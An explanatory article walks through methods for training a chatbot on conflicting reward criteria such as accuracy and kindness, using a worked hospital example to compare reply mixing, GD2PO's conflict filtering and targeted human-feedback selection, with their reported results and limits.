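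Suppose the reward is equally likely to be accuracy or kindness, and the chatbot writes two replies. If both are always A, the better one scores 8 when accuracy is the reward and 2 when kindness is, an average of 5. If both are always B, it scores 5 in either case. But if the chatbot picks A half the time, the better reply averages 7.25 for accuracy and 4.25 for kindness, or 5.75 overall, which is the most any mixture can achieve. If accuracy were the right reward with a probability of 0.6, the best mixture would be A 60% of the time.

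GX-Chen and colleagues prove a general version for several equally likely reward functions, each with its own single correct answer. If training draws at least two replies at a time, the best chatbot gives all the correct answers equally often. The theorem doesn't cover graded scores like those of A and B, though the method accepts them. The researchers also report favourable results from large-scale experiments on language-model reasoning.

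The extra 0.75 points are available only if someone can choose the better of the two replies. A patient who receives one at random still gets 5 points on average. The method is therefore most useful when users see several drafts or can ask again, or when developers plan to adapt the chatbot to individual users later. Like methods that preserve options under an uncertain reward, it avoids committing too early, but it doesn't determine which reply the hospital should send.

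### Leaving out conflicting updates

In GD2PO, Liu and colleagues keep the rewards separate for longer and ignore replies on which they conflict. For each criterion, the algorithm calculates a reply's advantage, which is the number of standard deviations by which it beats the average of the replies to the same prompt. The strict version then drops every reply with a positive advantage on one criterion and a negative one on another. The softer version calculates

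|sum of weighted advantages| / (sum of their absolute values)

and drops replies for which this ratio isn't above a threshold. Prompts with few remaining replies also get smaller updates.

Suppose replies to the patient average 5 on both criteria, with a standard deviation of 2. Reply A's advantages are +1.5 and −1.5, which cancel under equal weights, so A had no direct effect on training even before the filter. The filter matters more for a reply that scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for kindness, which has advantages of +2 and −0.5. Its ratio is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, so the softer version keeps it at a threshold of 0.5 and drops it at 0.8, while the strict version always drops it. A reply that scores 6 on both criteria stays in. The strict filter can therefore teach the chatbot to write replies that score 6 and 6 but not replies that score 9 and 4, although the latter have a higher average (6.5 rather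 than 6).

Like a pessimistic reward, GD2PO shifts training towards replies on which the criteria agree, but it doesn't directly push contested replies down. The measured benefits are small. On a tool-use benchmark with two rewards, the strict version's rate of correct calls was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points higher than the best alternative's, while the standard deviation between runs was 1.6 to 5 points. For helpfulness and safety, the average score rose from 5.76 to 5.81 on one model and from 5.60 to 5.70 on another. The same reward models supplied the training signal and the test scores, so these gains don't show that people would like the replies better.

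Conflicts between helpfulness and safety continued throughout training, while conflicts in the tool tasks were often concentrated near the start. A filter suits conflicts that fade as the chatbot improves, but if a conflict is a lasting trade-off, the filter keeps removing the replies where it occurs.

### Sending conflicts to people

The remaining option is to ask for more feedback. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) look for replies on which the chatbot and the reward model disagree, either because the chatbot is unlikely to write a reply that gets a high reward or because it is likely to write one that gets a low reward. They standardise each reply's reward and the log of its probability across several replies to the same prompt, then take the gap between them. If a reply's reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 1 standard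 deviation below, the gap is 2.5. They select prompts where reward and probability rank the replies differently and the average gap is large, send those replies for review, and retrain the reward model on the feedback before training the chatbot.

For the safety test, the team trained the chatbot and the reward model on largely different categories of harm, so each had gaps in its training. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave the feedback in place of human reviewers. The table shows the average score from a stronger reward model at the threshold that worked best.

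| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra feedback | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Feedback on random replies | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| Feedback on the same number of conflicting replies | −3.53 | 3.31 |

Choosing the conflicting cases clearly beat choosing at random, and a second set of tests with feedback from a reward model gave similar results. But no people took part in the tests, and human reviewers might find these cases harder than average. Long replies have lower probabilities because they contain more words, so the method may flag some replies just because they are long and well rated.

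It is also designed to detect a different kind of conflict from the one in reply A. If A's total reward of 5 is average for the prompt, and the chatbot is about as likely to write A as any other reply, the gap is zero and nobody reviews A. A developer would have to add a check for conflicts between the separate criteria. Reviewers could then correct a wrong score for accuracy or kindness, but if both scores are right, they would need the hospital's range of weights to choose between A and B.
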